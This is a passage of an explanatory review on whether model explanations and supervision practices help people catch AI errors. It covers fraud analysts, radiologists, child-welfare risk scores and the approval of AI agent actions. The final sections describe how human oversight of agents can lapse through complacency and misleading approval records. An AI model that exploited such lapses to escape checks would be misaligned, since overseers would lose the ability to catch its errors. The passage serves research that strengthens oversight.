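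The small number of proposals also limits the result. GPT-4 rejected 28 of the 48, 17 of them on subjective criteria, and only some of these rejections can have been wrong. Hundreds of people judged those proposals, but everyone who saw reasons for a given proposal saw the same text. A few unusually persuasive texts could therefore account for much of the effect, however many people took part.

### Fraud analysts and the realism of a test

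In fraud review, the right answer is easier to establish because past transactions have known outcomes. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) summarises an experiment with the fraud detection company Feedzai. Professional analysts approved or declined past online purchases after seeing the details of each purchase and a model's risk score. In some conditions, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). None of the three improved the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone.

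An earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), also used fraud analysts and a working model, and its results favoured explanations over the score alone. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe (2022) reports "drastically different conclusions" from a later, more realistic test. Amarasinghe warns that seemingly trivial design choices can mislead, and recommends that the task, data, users and measures of success match the intended use.

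Changing only the measure of success can reverse a study's result. Suppose one analyst reviews 100 purchases and makes one mistake, approving a fraudulent $2,000 order. Another reviews 100 and makes three mistakes, declining three honest orders of $30 each. The first analyst is more accurate (99% against 97%), but her mistake probably costs the shop far more. Likewise, an explanation could make analysts more accurate on small orders and still lose the shop money.

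The choice of cases also affects the result. In the fraud system used in the 2021 experiment, analysts review only the purchases the model is unsure about. A test with many easy cases would favour any explanation that made people follow the score, because the score is usually right in those cases. But a redesign that changes both the cases and the measure can't show how much each change contributed to the new result.

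Chen and Talwalkar also describe a way to test whether an explanation contains useful information before involving analysts. Researchers train another model to recognise fraud from what an analyst would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't make that model more accurate, it probably adds little that an analyst could use. At Feedzai, this test supported the negative result from the experiment with people.

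This suggests that the analysts weren't simply ignoring good evidence. LIME and SHAP use only the model and the data about the purchase, so they can direct an analyst's attention to details already on the screen but can't add new facts about the purchase, such as whether someone has stolen the customer's card.

A related experiment tested highlighting that didn't try to explain the model, alongside highlighting from standard explanation methods. Participants matched a summary to an article, a simpler stand-in for matching a research paper to a suitable reviewer. Highlighting from standard explanation methods made them more confident, and most found it helpful, but their decisions were significantly worse than with the model's prediction alone.

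In one example, the standard methods didn't clearly mark a phrase about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others. The researchers' own method marked similar passages in the two documents, whether or not the model had relied on them. People did better with this method than with the prediction alone. Chen and Talwalkar conclude that designers should show people information suited to the task. But the participants weren't experts doing their own jobs, so the study is weaker evidence about people at work than the fraud experiment.

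### Heat maps in a factory and a hospital

Explanations helped professionals in experiments that Senoner and colleagues reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024). Workers at an electronics factory inspected products for defects, and radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Adding a heat map to the model's prediction raised performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 points among the radiologists.

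These results are good evidence that heat maps can help people at work. The experiments included a condition in which people saw only the model's decision, the participants were professionals doing familiar kinds of task, and the heat maps helped in two different jobs.

The difference from fraud review may be that an inspector can look where a heat map points and may then see the defect, whereas an analyst can't tell from a highlighted customer address whether a purchase is fraudulent. But this can't explain everything, because heat maps did not significantly help the neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours or reduce over-reliance among radiologists reading mammograms. The value of a heat map probably also depends on how precisely it marks the problem and how easily a professional would have found the problem without it.

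### Wrong risk scores and unexplained diagnoses

A fault in a working system can sometimes show whether people notice errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines such a fault. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the scores, and the researchers later calculated the correct ones.

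Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, which may have made a wrong score look implausible. So people can catch some errors without an explanation if they have independent evidence. But "wrong" in this study means that the score differed from the model's intended output, and even a correctly calculated score can be a bad guide to whether a child is in danger.

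Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. The radiologists' AI tools gave results without reasons, and radiologists became less certain when a result differed from their own view. They regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements in only one department, where they diagnosed lung cancer. Those radiologists had developed ways of questioning a result and comparing it with what they knew. In the other two departments, the AI's results had little influence on the final diagnosis.

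Observation showed that the radiologists in those two departments made little use of their tools. A usage record might show many overrides there, which could look like careful checking. The study didn't randomly assign departments to different ways of working, so differences between the tools or the diagnoses may explain some of the contrast.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Many agents can ask for permission before each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared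 with 5% for new users.

Anthropic suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation fits both trends, but people may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks or notice its mistakes too late to prevent them.

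Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to distinguish three ways of supervising an agent: steering it by setting its task and permissions beforehand, monitoring it as it works, and auditing its actions afterwards. A scientist might let an agent run freely on a copy of her data and inspect the results before using them. She would look careless in a record of approvals, although she may check more thoroughly than someone who clicks "approve" fifty times. The report describes all three practices as necessary but limited, partly because agents act quickly and a small mistake can affect several systems.

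Automatic approval can also increase because users have good reason to trust the agent more, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether they are catching errors. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them wrong, and a user approves 90. A year later, she approves 99 out of 100 actions from a newer agent. If only one of those 100 actions is wrong, she may have caught every error both times. If ten are still wrong, she has approved at least nine wrong actions.

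People may become complacent about checking, especially when errors are rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. A careful reviewer finds about one error in every 20 checks if 5% of actions are wrong, but about one in every 1,000 if 0.1% are wrong. An employer who pays only for errors found would then have to pay 50 times as much per error to reward each check equally. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people checked more carefully when right answers earned them more, which supports part of this argument.

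Another problem with usage records is that experienced users differ from new users in more than practice. People who find an agent unreliable may stop using it, leaving those with better reasons to trust it. The remaining users may also choose tasks that suit it. Automatic approval could then become more common even if nobody changed their habits.

More detailed records don't necessarily show how carefully people check a model's decisions. In the MIT Solve experiment, Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks and reported that people who clicked more were more likely to override GPT-4's factual rejections when they saw its reasons. They took this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But their estimates imply that, even when the reasons were shown, people who clicked more were slightly less likely to pass a proposal GPT-4 had rejected (−0.394 + 0.285 = −0.109 on the draft's scale). The form also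 asked people to select a reason whenever they rejected a proposal, so rejecting one took extra clicks however carefully they had read it.

To tell justified trust from complacency, researchers could check a sample of approved actions, including automatic ones, or plant harmless errors and record who catches them. They would also have to count errors that people prevented through permissions or corrected in a later audit. Otherwise, a user who supervises well in those ways would seem to miss every error she let the agent make.
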